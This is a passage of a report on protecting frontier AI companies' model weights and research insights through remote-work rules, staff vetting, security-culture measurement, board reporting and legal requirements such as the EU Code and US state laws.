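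Souppaya and Scarfone also suggest giving the most access to the devices the organisation controls best. In their example, company-owned computers can reach many systems, while personal computers and contractors' machines can reach only a few. Personal phones and tablets get one or two lower-risk services, such as webmail. An AI company should be careful about allowing webmail on these devices, since a researcher's email may contain unpublished results. RAND's ISL3 benchmark restricts email on phones and suggests that a company might disallow it entirely.

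Contractors need particular attention because a company can require them by contract to secure their laptops but generally has no automatic way to enforce this. Lending them managed laptops costs more than adding a contract clause, but it lets the company check that the laptops are secure.

All remote connections should pass through a well-protected server at the edge of the network, which applies the policy before it lets any traffic in. Administrators should keep that server fully updated and manage it only from trusted machines, because an intruder who controls it can eavesdrop on everyone who connects. Souppaya and Scarfone accept that an organisation may prohibit remote access altogether for especially sensitive information, so RAND's strictest levels are compatible with their advice.

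Souppaya and Scarfone's 2016 guide predates AI agents that can keep working on an unattended laptop. NIST (2020) asked for comments on an update after the pandemic had sent many office workers home, but in April 2026 its page for the guide still listed Revision 3 as a draft. Companies can use the 2016 version for its basic rules, and should add phishing-resistant authentication and separate accounts for agents.

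### The LastPass breach

A well-known breach through a home computer happened in 2022 at LastPass, which makes a password manager. RAND cites it as an example of stolen credentials. According to LastPass, the attacker targeted one of four engineers who had access to the keys for the company's cloud backups. The attacker exploited a flaw in media software on the engineer's home computer to install a program that recorded keystrokes. The program captured the master password to the engineer's corporate vault after the engineer had completed multifactor authentication.

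LastPass had already limited this access to very few people, so the attacker knew whom to target. The extra login step didn't help because the attacker already controlled the machine the engineer used to complete it.

A rule against personal devices would have blocked this attack route if LastPass had enforced it technically. A managed laptop used at home would probably not have had the media software on it. A rule requiring three days a week in the office would have left the engineer just as exposed on the two days at home. The case is much stronger evidence for managed devices than for office attendance.

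### Hiring people nobody has met

A company can also give a managed laptop to the wrong person. KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff noticed the malware and isolated the laptop, and the company said the worker had gained no access to its data.

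Workers in such schemes often use a "laptop farm", a house in the United States where an accomplice receives employers' laptops and keeps them online. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, while the employer sees a connection from an American address. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said her operation helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies.

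These workers mainly aim to earn wages for their government, although some also steal data. An intelligence service could use the same method to place somebody inside an AI company. Checking the laptop's location would not expose a laptop farm, because the laptop is where the employee claims to live. A background check on a stolen identity may also find nothing, because the identity's real owner has done nothing wrong.

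The simplest defence is to meet each new employee in person before granting access. One of the interviewers checks the employee's identity documents, confirms that this is the person they interviewed, and hands over the laptop. A remote employee has to make one trip. If they can't travel, a colleague or a trusted agent could go to them. Companies should do this for everyone, since an impostor may be using an American identity.

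After that meeting, the company should check for software or hardware that allows remote control of the laptop. It should also ask questions if a new hire wants the equipment sent to a different address. These measures would not stop a planted employee who uses a real name and is willing to come to the office every day.

### Attendance rules and security rules

Employers usually justify office attendance rules by saying that people work better together, and many of these rules were never meant to protect secrets. In job advertisements from 2025, OpenAI described a hybrid arrangement with three days a week in the office, while Anthropic expected staff to be in one of its offices at least a quarter of the time. Google and Meta had also adopted three days a week for most office staff. These numbers may have changed since.

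Requiring staff to work in the office a set number of days each week does little for security by itself. A researcher who came in from Tuesday to Thursday could still open documents describing the company's best training method at home on Friday. A security rule specifies which tasks people may do where and on which devices, and it applies every day. OpenAI was reportedly closer to this approach by 2025, when it developed some sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments.

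An auditor can check whether a new attendance rule is a security measure by comparing what a researcher can open from home now with what she could open last year. If the rule did not change that access, the company introduced it for some other reason. That reason may be good, but the company should not count the rule as a security measure.

Regular office attendance can still have some security benefits. Colleagues who know each other's voices may be quicker to doubt a strange phone call, and people may find it easier to mention a worry over lunch than to write it in a form. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, and they don't depend on a particular number of days.

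### How strong the case for restriction is

The LastPass and KnowBe4 incidents show that attackers can exploit remote work, but not that companies with many remote staff suffer more breaches. Comparing breach rates would not settle the question, because companies that allow remote work may differ in size, industry and use of cloud services, and those that forbid it may also have stricter security in other ways. In 2020 millions of people began working from home while their employers hurriedly bought new software, so a later rise in attacks could have several causes.

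The recent cases at AI companies don't help much either. Outsiders got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that they did so through anybody's home network.

A lack of known leaks is equally weak evidence that none have occurred. An insider told Gladstone about a security official at an AI company who saw no reason to worry about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. The Harris brothers, who run Gladstone, were baffled that anyone expected a thief to show off stolen work. Similarly, a company that has never traced a leak to a café cannot conclude that nobody has read a researcher's screen there.

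Many risks also remain when staff work in an office. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room allegedly entered the room to do it. The testers who often captured sensitive information by sight did so inside ordinary offices. Linwei Ding's badge allegedly made him appear to be at Google while he was in China. A recruited insider may even prefer the office, where he can overhear more and ask questions without leaving a written record.

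Restrictions are therefore easiest to justify when it is clear how they block an attack. Requiring managed devices stops attackers from getting in through a family computer, and keeping the company's most valuable training recipe off all laptops means that a thief who steals one from a hotel room won't find the recipe on it. There is much less reason to think that bringing the sales department back to the office would protect the recipe or the model weights.

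### What the company gives up

A strict office rule shrinks the pool of people a company can hire, because some candidates can't or won't move. It may also drive away current staff. In a trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, published in 2024, the economist Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues compared staff who could work from home two days a week with staff who came in every day. Resignations were about a third lower in the hybrid group, and its performance reviews were no worse. The trial did not test fully remote work. Its 1,612 participants were graduates in jobs such as engineering, marketing and finance, so the effect may be larger or smaller for AI researchers, who have unusual bargaining power.

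Resignations are also a security risk, because former employees remember the algorithmic insights they learned. If a rule requiring office work caused ten researchers to move to competitors, it could expose more information than letting them work on their home networks would have.

Restricting remote work burdens some employees more than others. For an employee who uses a wheelchair or has a condition that flares up without warning, working at home may be what makes the job possible. A parent or someone who looks after a sick relative may lose hours of paid work to a commute. Employers in many countries also have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and should get legal advice before they impose a rule without exceptions.

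A company can often avoid the conflict by changing where tasks are done instead of asking people to relocate. A researcher who can come in only one day a week could handle restricted material that day and do the rest of her analysis at home, using summaries that reveal no secrets. If several employees live in the same region, a small secured office near their homes may be worth the rent. The company should offer these options before anyone has to ask for them, since a person who must disclose a medical condition to five managers may decide to leave instead.

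### An example policy

The hypothetical AI company described earlier has 1,000 employees, including about 30 core staff who can see or control access to the complete recipe for its next model. Its leaders have chosen ISL3 for most research, with some stricter rules for the core group, and their remote-work policy fits into one table.

| Task | Company office | Home, on a managed laptop | Hotel, train or café |
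|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email and published work | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a privacy screen |
| Product code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a privacy screen and no calls about it |
| Queries to an unreleased model through the internal interface | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreleased research methods | Yes | Yes, through a remote desktop that blocks copying; calls behind a closed door | No |
| The complete training recipe | Yes, in the core team's area | No | No |
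| Direct access to weights, or to the accounts that control it | Yes, with a second person | Only under the emergency rule | No |

Most of the 800 general staff see little change apart from the ban on personal devices. The 170 research staff can still work from home, but need somewhere private to talk. If one of them shares a one-room flat, the company pays for a headset and books an office room for sensitive calls.

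Anyone who wants an exception has to fill in a form naming the task, the place and an end date within 90 days. The executive responsible for security decides, and records the measures that will reduce the added risk. If a core researcher breaks her leg, for example, the company lends her a locked-down laptop and a colleague in the office handles anything that requires the full recipe. The chief executive has to use the same form, and the security executive would refuse his request to read the recipe on a private jet.

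Before a trip abroad, staff collect a loan laptop that holds only what they need for the trip. Core staff also leave their usual work phones at home. All staff keep the laptop with them rather than in a hotel safe, and turn it off before they reach a border. If an officer inspects it or takes it out of sight, they stop using it and tell the security team as soon as they safely can. When they return, the security team examines the laptop and erases it before anyone connects it to the internal network.

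**Example – a training run fails at night**

Suppose a large training run stops at 2 a.m., and the engineer on call lives 50 minutes from the office. The emergency rule lets her restart or pause the run from home, using an account that can't display the recipe or copy the weights. Her access ends automatically after two hours, and a second engineer approves the session and watches it. The restart fails and the repair requires the recipe, so she drives in. If the idle computers cost $50,000 an hour, her drive costs the company about $42,000. If this happens often, the company's leaders can compare that cost with the cost of keeping an engineer on site overnight.

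A company aiming for SL5 would have to be stricter. RAND's benchmark puts the security of the weights ahead of keeping the system running, and prohibits connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

The company looks for signs that people are getting round the policy. Blocked logins from personal devices may mean that staff find the managed laptops too slow. Core staff who keep phoning colleagues in the office to run a command or read out a result are doing office-only work remotely. A growing number of renewed exceptions suggests that the rule doesn't suit the job.

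In the third month, the security team compares badge records with computer activity. One core researcher leaves at five every day, but his office computer is busy until eleven. He has installed a remote-control program so he can collect his daughter from school and finish his experiments after she is asleep. The team removes the program and checks that nobody else has used it. His manager goes through the evening work with him and finds that only a fifth of it involves the recipe. From then on, he does that part before five and the rest at home on a managed laptop.

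## Measuring security culture inside the company

The security team found that researcher's remote-control program only because it compared badge records with computer activity. Leaders need similar evidence about the whole staff's habits, and they need several kinds because any single figure can look good for the wrong reason.

### Four kinds of measure

A company can count security activity, ask staff about their attitudes, record what they do, or test whether an attacker gets through.

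| Kind | Examples | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Courses completed, policies signed | That the company delivered the training | Whether anybody learned or changed anything |
| Attitudes | Surveys, interviews | What staff think of the rules, and whether they fear reporting a mistake | What they do when they are busy |
| Behaviour | Reporting rate, spot checks, overdue access removals | What staff did in the cases that somebody checked | Why they did it, or whether a skilled attacker would fail |
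| Resistance to attack | Red-team exercises that include social engineering | Whether one attack worked and how soon anybody noticed | Whether a different attack would work |

Overdue access removals are an especially useful measure because the company can check every case instead of a sample, by comparing its full list of leavers and transfers with its list of open accounts. The result also doesn't depend on employees' answers, which can be skewed by politeness.

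Changes in the reporting rate can be hard to interpret. If reports of suspicious messages fall from 40 to 20 a month, attackers may have sent fewer messages or staff may be reporting fewer of those they receive. Simulated phishing avoids this problem because the company knows how many messages it sent.

Researchers have developed many security awareness questionnaires, but these mostly cover what people know. *A systematic literature review of cybersecurity scales assessing information security awareness* counted 18 studies that covered knowledge and awareness and only six that covered activities and compliance.

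### The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire

Researchers at Australia's defence science agency and the University of Adelaide developed one of the better-tested instruments, an online survey called the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q). According to the Defence Science and Technology Group (2016), an organisation can send all its staff a link, and the results show where they are vulnerable.

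Staff answer the questionnaire's 63 items on a five-point scale. *Leveraging human factors in cybersecurity* lists its seven focus areas as password management, email use, internet use, mobile computing, social networking, incident reporting and information handling. Each area has items on staff's knowledge of the rules, their attitude towards them and their behaviour. For incident reporting, a company might ask staff whether they must report a lost badge, whether they think reporting it is worth the trouble, and whether they would do so.

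The design assumes that people who know the rules better will have a better attitude towards them, and so behave more safely. Parsons, McCormac and colleagues tested this on 500 Australian employees in *The Development of the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire*. Knowledge, attitude and behaviour rose together, but attitude accounted for far more of the variation in behaviour than knowledge did. If staff score well on knowledge and badly on attitude, another course will probably achieve little, and managers should look for a rule that people find pointless or too slow. This study also relied on self-reported behaviour.

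McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2017), in *A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness and the Identification of Bias*, gave the questionnaire to 197 working Australians twice, about four weeks apart. The answers were consistent between the two rounds and among related items. But people can exaggerate equally both times, so consistent answers may still be inaccurate. Three items added to identify people who give socially desirable answers were less reliable.

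A test against actual behaviour is more informative. Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) had 112 university students complete the questionnaire and take part in a laboratory phishing experiment. Students with higher questionnaire scores did better in the experiment. This suggests that the scores reflect more than a tendency to give the expected answers, although a laboratory task with students covers only a small part of what the questionnaire asks about.

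An AI company would also need items on elicitation, compartments and AI agents. The existing tests would not cover them, so the company should compare the answers with its own records before relying on them.

### The IAEA's self-assessment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states protect nuclear material, has published a broader method. Its *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) lists 30 characteristics of a good security culture. Seventeen concern management systems, eight leaders' behaviour and five staff behaviour. Each characteristic has a list of indicators, such as whether leaders follow the procedures themselves.

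A team from several departments carries out the assessment in six stages. It wins support across the organisation, writes a plan, collects data, analyses it, sorts the findings into red, yellow and green, and reports them so that managers can draw up an action plan. The team can combine four methods of collecting data.

The first is a survey on a chosen topic, such as whether people follow procedures. The team turns the relevant indicators into 25 to 35 statements, and staff score each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). An average below 4 is rated red, 4 to 5 yellow, and above 5 green. The IAEA suggests surveying 40 to 50 percent of the main workforce and allowing 40 to 60 minutes per person. Surveying 450 people at 50 minutes each would take 375 hours of staff time.

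The average can hide disagreement. If 70 people give a statement a 6 and 30 give it a 3, the average is 5.1, which is green, although three people in ten disagree. The IAEA therefore recommends plotting the full spread of answers. It also recommends using only positively worded statements, which makes scoring easier but may inflate the results, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

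Interviews can explain such a split. In one of the IAEA's invented cases, staff disagree about whether their organisation values security. Managers who saw only the survey might order more training. The team considers four explanations: security staff and other staff see things differently, new employees haven't adapted, senior managers set a poor example, or senior managers' messages don't reach staff. Further interviews rule out the first two. One possible cause is a habit of exempting senior people from tedious access checks, which suggests to everyone else that security is unimportant.

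The team also reviews documents, including policies, training records and incident reports. If the same kind of breach keeps recurring after corrective action, the cause may be weak leadership or a failure to learn. Finally, the team observes meetings, shift changes and drills. People behave differently when watched, so according to the IAEA, observations recorded earlier are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised campaign.

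The team draws conclusions from the survey and the interviews separately, then compares them. Participation is voluntary and answers are confidential, which encourages honesty. But staff who distrust management may decline to take part, so the results should include the response rate.

The published tests of the HAIS-Q used Australian employees and students, and the IAEA wrote its method for organisations that handle radioactive material. This doesn't show whether any AI company has used either one, and a company could do so without publishing anything. *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility* describes a trial of a draft of the IAEA's method, but the trial's direct results had to stay confidential.

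An AI company could try the IAEA's method on a small scale first. Its managers could go through the indicators themselves, as the IAEA suggests, and then commission interviews in the two or three teams that hold the most sensitive insights.

### Good ratings before the Y-12 intrusion

Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and defaced a building that stores highly enriched uranium. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) compares the site's earlier ratings with what investigators found.

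| Evidence before the intrusion | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| Since at least 2010, quarterly reports had rated the guard force and physical security positively | The reports relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves |
| In May 2012, an assessment indicated a high probability of detecting intruders | It covered only the alarm system, and the guards responded badly when the alarms went off |
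| Staff periodically tested the security equipment | They checked that a device sent a signal, not that all its features worked |
| Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment | Nobody had analysed the combined effect of the faults, and a camera covering the break-in area had been out for about six months |

The guards' behaviour was worse than the ratings suggested. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another did not notice the trespassers on his camera. When the trespassers hammered on the wall, guards assumed they were maintenance workers. A senior official thought that false alarms and long-standing substitutes for broken equipment may have made the guards complacent.

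Earlier inspections had shown that people could distort the site's records. In 2005 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that guards at the Oak Ridge Reservation, which includes Y-12, had signed attendance lists for training they did not receive. The guards spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than the plan required, but the contractor reported the planned hours as actual hours. In 2004, inspectors confirmed that two guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios beforehand.

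A month after the intrusion, guards at Y-12 nearly took another test that they had been sent in advance. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) reports that an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The inspectors had emailed the test to the site for comment, and contractor staff had forwarded it, with the answers, to the guards it was meant to test. The staff said they thought it was a training aid and had not intended to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account because the document was clearly marked as a test.

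The two offices disagreed about the cause. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Y-12, blamed a contractor official who had abused a position of trust. The inspector general also blamed the oversight system, because federal officials knew too little to review the test themselves and left it to the contractor. Both explanations give an AI company reason not to let the people being assessed choose the sample, see the questions in advance or write up the result.

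The inspector general completed the first inquiry in about a month and did not verify everything officials said. The intrusion also made weaknesses look more obvious than they had seemed beforehand. But the six-month camera fault was on the daily list, so managers could have acted on it without hindsight.

### Figures that improve when security does not

Because easy lures draw fewer clicks, a company can lower its click rate by sending a larger share of them. At the rates in the fintech trial, about 7 percent for easy lures and 15 percent for hard ones, a company that sends equal numbers of each would report 11 percent. If nine in ten of its lures were easy the next quarter, it would report 7.8 percent, even if employees were no more careful. The security team should report easy and hard lures separately, or keep the proportion of each the same.

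Completion targets have a different flaw. A manager whose department must reach 100 percent by Friday has a slight incentive to let people click straight through a course, and none to have them read it slowly. The signed attendance lists at Oak Ridge are an extreme example. A company still needs completion records to see who has missed a course, but it should not reward managers for the percentage.

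Staff may also give flattering survey answers if they doubt their anonymity, and a survey that asks for job level and office location is barely anonymous in a team of six. The company can combine groups of fewer than ten people and have an outside firm hold the raw answers. It can also ask about events, such as "Did you see anyone let a stranger through a secure door last month?", because people can answer that honestly without criticising themselves.

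### Two calculations for small samples

Suppose security staff visit 30 randomly chosen desks after hours and find no restricted papers. If the true share of desks with a violation is p, the chance of 30 clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If staff check 30 desks and find no restricted papers, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In an office with 200 desks, that would mean restricted papers on 19 of them. About 300 clean checks would be needed to bring the limit down to 1 percent. The calculation assumes that staff chose the desks at random and warned nobody, so a clean result on a day when everyone expects a check shows very little.

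The second calculation tests whether a lower click rate is more than luck. Suppose 30 of 500 people clicked on a simulated message last quarter, and 20 of a different 500 clicked on an equally difficult one this quarter. The rate has fallen from 6 to 4 percent, which a slide could present as a one-third improvement. With both groups combined, the rate is 5 percent, and the z-score is

z = (0.06 − 0.04) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.45.

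Statisticians usually want a z-score of at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as unlikely to be due to chance. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15 percent of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

The improvement may still be real, but the company would need almost 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it. A company of 1,000 can combine results from several quarters in which the messages were equally difficult, or give more weight to measures that cover every case, such as overdue access removals.

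### Red-team exercises that include staff

In a red-team exercise, testers attack the company with its permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that AI companies run such exercises and regularly assess their security controls. It describes the exercises as simulated attacks on systems and networks and does not mention deceiving staff. An exercise limited to systems and networks would miss social engineering, which the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought feasible even for the weakest attackers.

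A fuller exercise might give testers two weeks to copy a harmless marker file from a restricted research folder. They could phone the help desk posing as a researcher who has lost her hardware key, write to a researcher posing as a conference organiser, or follow someone through a door. The company records how far they got, when an employee first reported something odd and when the security team stopped them.

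**Example – the lost key**

Suppose a tester impersonates an employee and persuades the help desk at 10 a.m. on Tuesday to register a new key. At 10:40 one of the employee's colleagues notices the change and reports it. Nobody on the security team opens the report until Thursday, and by then the tester has the file. The help desk needs a stricter recovery procedure, but the larger failure is that a correct report went unread for two days. If the company had counted only how many people were deceived, it would have retrained the help desk without fixing the delay in reading reports.

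These exercises need the same precautions as simulated phishing, and a senior executive should approve the limits in writing. Testers should not use threats, romance, relatives or invented medical emergencies, and they should carry a letter that guards can verify. As few people as possible should know the dates, and none of them should manage the staff being tested.

A successful attack in an exercise proves that one route is open, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the company is secure, because a real spy can spend longer and try something else. The company should vary the routes from one exercise to the next, and repeat any successful attack after fixing the weakness it exposed.

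### A one-page report for the board

Directors can't use forty charts every quarter, so the proposed page below, for the hypothetical company of 1,000 people, has eight indicators. Each has a threshold, and the directors agree in advance what will happen when a result crosses it.

| Indicator | Threshold | Decision it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of leavers and transferred staff still open after one working day | Any with research access, or more than three others | The security team checks what the accounts opened; after two bad quarters, the board funds automatic removal |
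| People who can reach the complete training recipe or the weights | More than 35 | Project leads justify each name within a week, and everyone else loses access |
| Violations found in 60 random spot checks | More than two | The security executive removes the commonest cause and repeats the checks within a month |
| Reports of a simulated phishing message of fixed difficulty | Under 15% of recipients report it, or the first report takes over 30 minutes | The company repairs the reporting channel before it buys more training |
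| Staff warnings that still have no decision | Any older than 30 days | The person responsible explains the delay to the board's security committee |
| Security exceptions that managers have granted | More than 20 open, or any older than 90 days | Old exceptions end unless the manager defends them to the committee |
| Latest red-team exercise | Testers reached restricted material, or went unnoticed for a day | The next launch waits until the repair passes a retest |
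| Staff who say they can safely report a mistake, surveyed twice a year | Under 75% agree, or under 60% respond | An outsider interviews the groups with the lowest scores |

The thresholds are starting points based on judgement. Directors should set their own before they see the first results, because otherwise they will be tempted to choose limits the company already meets. Training completion is not included because a difference between 96 and 98 percent should not change any board decision.

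The line on exceptions measures managers' behaviour. It should show how many exceptions each senior manager granted, how old they are and how many benefit executives. Managers could lower the number by not recording exceptions, so internal auditors should compare the register with actual settings, for example by searching for accounts that can log in without a hardware key. They should also draw the spot-check sample and report directly to the board.

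Some results will cross a threshold by chance. If the true violation rate is 2 percent, a quarterly sample of 60 checks will contain more than two violations about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent of the time if the true rate is 10 percent. The first response to a bad sample should therefore take little effort, such as fixing the most common cause and checking again.

**Example – a page with no warnings**

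Suppose the spring report shows 34 people with access to the recipe or the weights, two violations in 60 spot checks and 19 open exceptions. All three figures are within their limits. One director has read about Y-12, where nobody added up the faults on the daily list, and asks how many of the violations and exceptions involve the same team. Both violations and 11 of the exceptions came from the group that runs the training clusters. Its manager granted the exceptions to meet a launch date. The committee ends nine of them that week and moves the launch back by ten days.

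## Meeting outside requirements and assessments

Directors can ask follow-up questions about security indicators, but regulators and customers usually see only what a company must or chooses to disclose. Several laws, codes and standards now influence what AI companies disclose about security. Most let the company write its own commitments, and few require anyone to check whether those commitments change how staff behave.

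### What each instrument asks for

The EU AI Office's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed rules on staff. Companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, or meet them another way. Its security rules are for providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

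California, New York and Illinois regulate "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The texts are AGORA's archive copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

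The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the European standards body ETSI has based a standard on it. Two older instruments apply to any industry. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of report in which an accountant examines a company's controls.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks |
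|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Providers of the most advanced models that sign it | The AI Office, mainly from the company's reports |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The Attorney General; no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with models in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue |
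| Illinois SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Companies that adopt them | Whomever the company or its customers choose |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies that want a certificate | A certification body |
| SOC 2 | Companies that commission a report | An independent accountant |

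The next table shows what they ask about people.

| Instrument | Leadership | Training | Insider risk | Remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Named responsibilities, resources and a "healthy risk culture" | Recognising and reporting insider threats | Background checks and "periodic personnel integrity testing" | Not named, but alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| California and New York | "Internal governance practices" | Not named | Protection of weights from "internal or external parties" | Not named |
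| Illinois | The same, plus an audit of the "empowerment of senior personnel" | Not named | The same | Not named |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No separate principle | The first principle: raise awareness of AI security threats | No separate principle | No separate principle |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Top managers must show leadership and commitment | Awareness, education and training | Screening, and duties that continue after someone leaves | A separate control |
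| SOC 2 | Board oversight and standards of conduct | Competent staff who know their duties | Access controls, often with background checks | Access controls apply, with no separate criterion |

Only ISO/IEC 27001 addresses remote work directly, and its control lets the company decide the rules. A company could therefore comply with every law in the table and still let researchers read its best training recipe in a café.

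The EU Code and the three state laws also concentrate on model weights. None of them has a specific measure for algorithmic insights, although RAND's experts thought some of the easiest thefts would target these. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 can cover research documents and conversations, but only if the company includes the research teams in the assessment.

### The EU Code on staff and leaders

A company that signs the Code first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That description closely matches RAND's OC3 attackers, so a signatory is aiming for something like SL3.

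The Code's security appendix calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. The company should recheck which people and programs can access those weights at least every six months. The appendix doesn't define "personnel integrity testing", so a company might send staff a questionnaire about honesty or have a tester ask an engineer to share a login. The second test would reveal much more about how people behave.

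Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the change to the AI Office. The training measure is meant to raise awareness of insider threats, so a company that doubts the value of an online course could propose short rehearsals instead.

The Code's rules for leaders cover all severe risks from a model, including those from its theft. One senior manager must support and monitor risk management, and cannot also be responsible for research or product development. A product chief could run the security work, as one reportedly does at OpenAI, but someone else would have to monitor it. Management must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

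The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. These come closer to measuring behaviour than anything in the state laws, but they are only examples, and a company may choose easier ones.

Signatories to the Code describe their Security Goal and protective measures in a report that they normally send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The AI Office receives the full report, except for any redactions required by national security law, while the public gets at most a summary. The Code asks for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company will usually judge that for itself. The Commission gained powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to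 the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). How well it can use them depends partly on staffing. In July 2025 the Code's drafting leaders supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

The three state laws require a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In California and Illinois, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including how it protects unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". In New York, it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics. None of the three laws lists specific security measures, so a company can limit what it has to comply with by promising little in its framework.

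New York's original RAISE Act would have made companies designate senior compliance personnel, but the amended law dropped that duty, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state could still add detail through regulations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power and almost ten years of experience regulating cybersecurity.

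The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same limits for Illinois. A public finding that a company broke its own security promises might cost it more in lost customers.

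All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. "We take insider risk seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, while "nobody can read unreleased weights before completing a background check" can turn out to be false on a particular date. The specific promise is riskier to publish but far more useful to an auditor. A company that later weakens such a promise has to publish its justification within 30 days if the change is material.

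In all three states, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so theft alone doesn't count. The EU Code, by contrast, lists the exfiltration of weights among the serious breaches that a signatory must report within five days of becoming aware of them.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these companies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as part of a wider move from company-written documents towards verification.

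The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. That assessment covers whether the company has designated senior people to implement the controls and given them real power. An auditor could check this by asking about the last three times a security executive stopped or delayed something, and what happened next.

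Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company selects and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't require it to change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor who hopes to be rehired may be reluctant to write a harsh report.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The methods section, which has to describe the information the auditor reviewed, is the best place for readers to start, because an audit based only on documents provides much less evidence about culture than one that included interviews.

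### How an auditor tests a clause

Suppose a company commits in its framework to requiring insider-risk training before anyone can read unreleased weights. The auditor begins with the policy, which should name the person responsible, say whether contractors are included and state who can grant exceptions. If the policy covers only "employees", the auditor has found a gap without needing to check the training records.

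The auditor then takes the list of people with access from the system that controls access, because a list from the training department might omit anyone the department forgot to train. For each person, the auditor compares the training date with the date access began.

Auditors often check a sample, which can miss a small problem. If 120 people have access and six of them skipped the training, a random sample of 25 has a 24 percent chance of including none of the six. The auditor can instead compare the full list of people with access against the full list of people who completed the training in an afternoon, and keep sampling for work that takes longer, such as interviews.

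The auditor interviews people separately, without their managers. Asking what they would do if a colleague wanted to borrow their badge, or when they last reported something odd, is better than asking whether they understand the policy, because people tend to say yes to that. The auditor should also interview whoever grants access and ask what happens when a senior researcher makes an urgent request.

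Finally, the auditor watches how the company grants access. With a senior executive's permission, she could request access for an invented new employee who has no training record. If an administrator approves the request within minutes because the project lead sounds impatient, the company isn't following its written rule on access.

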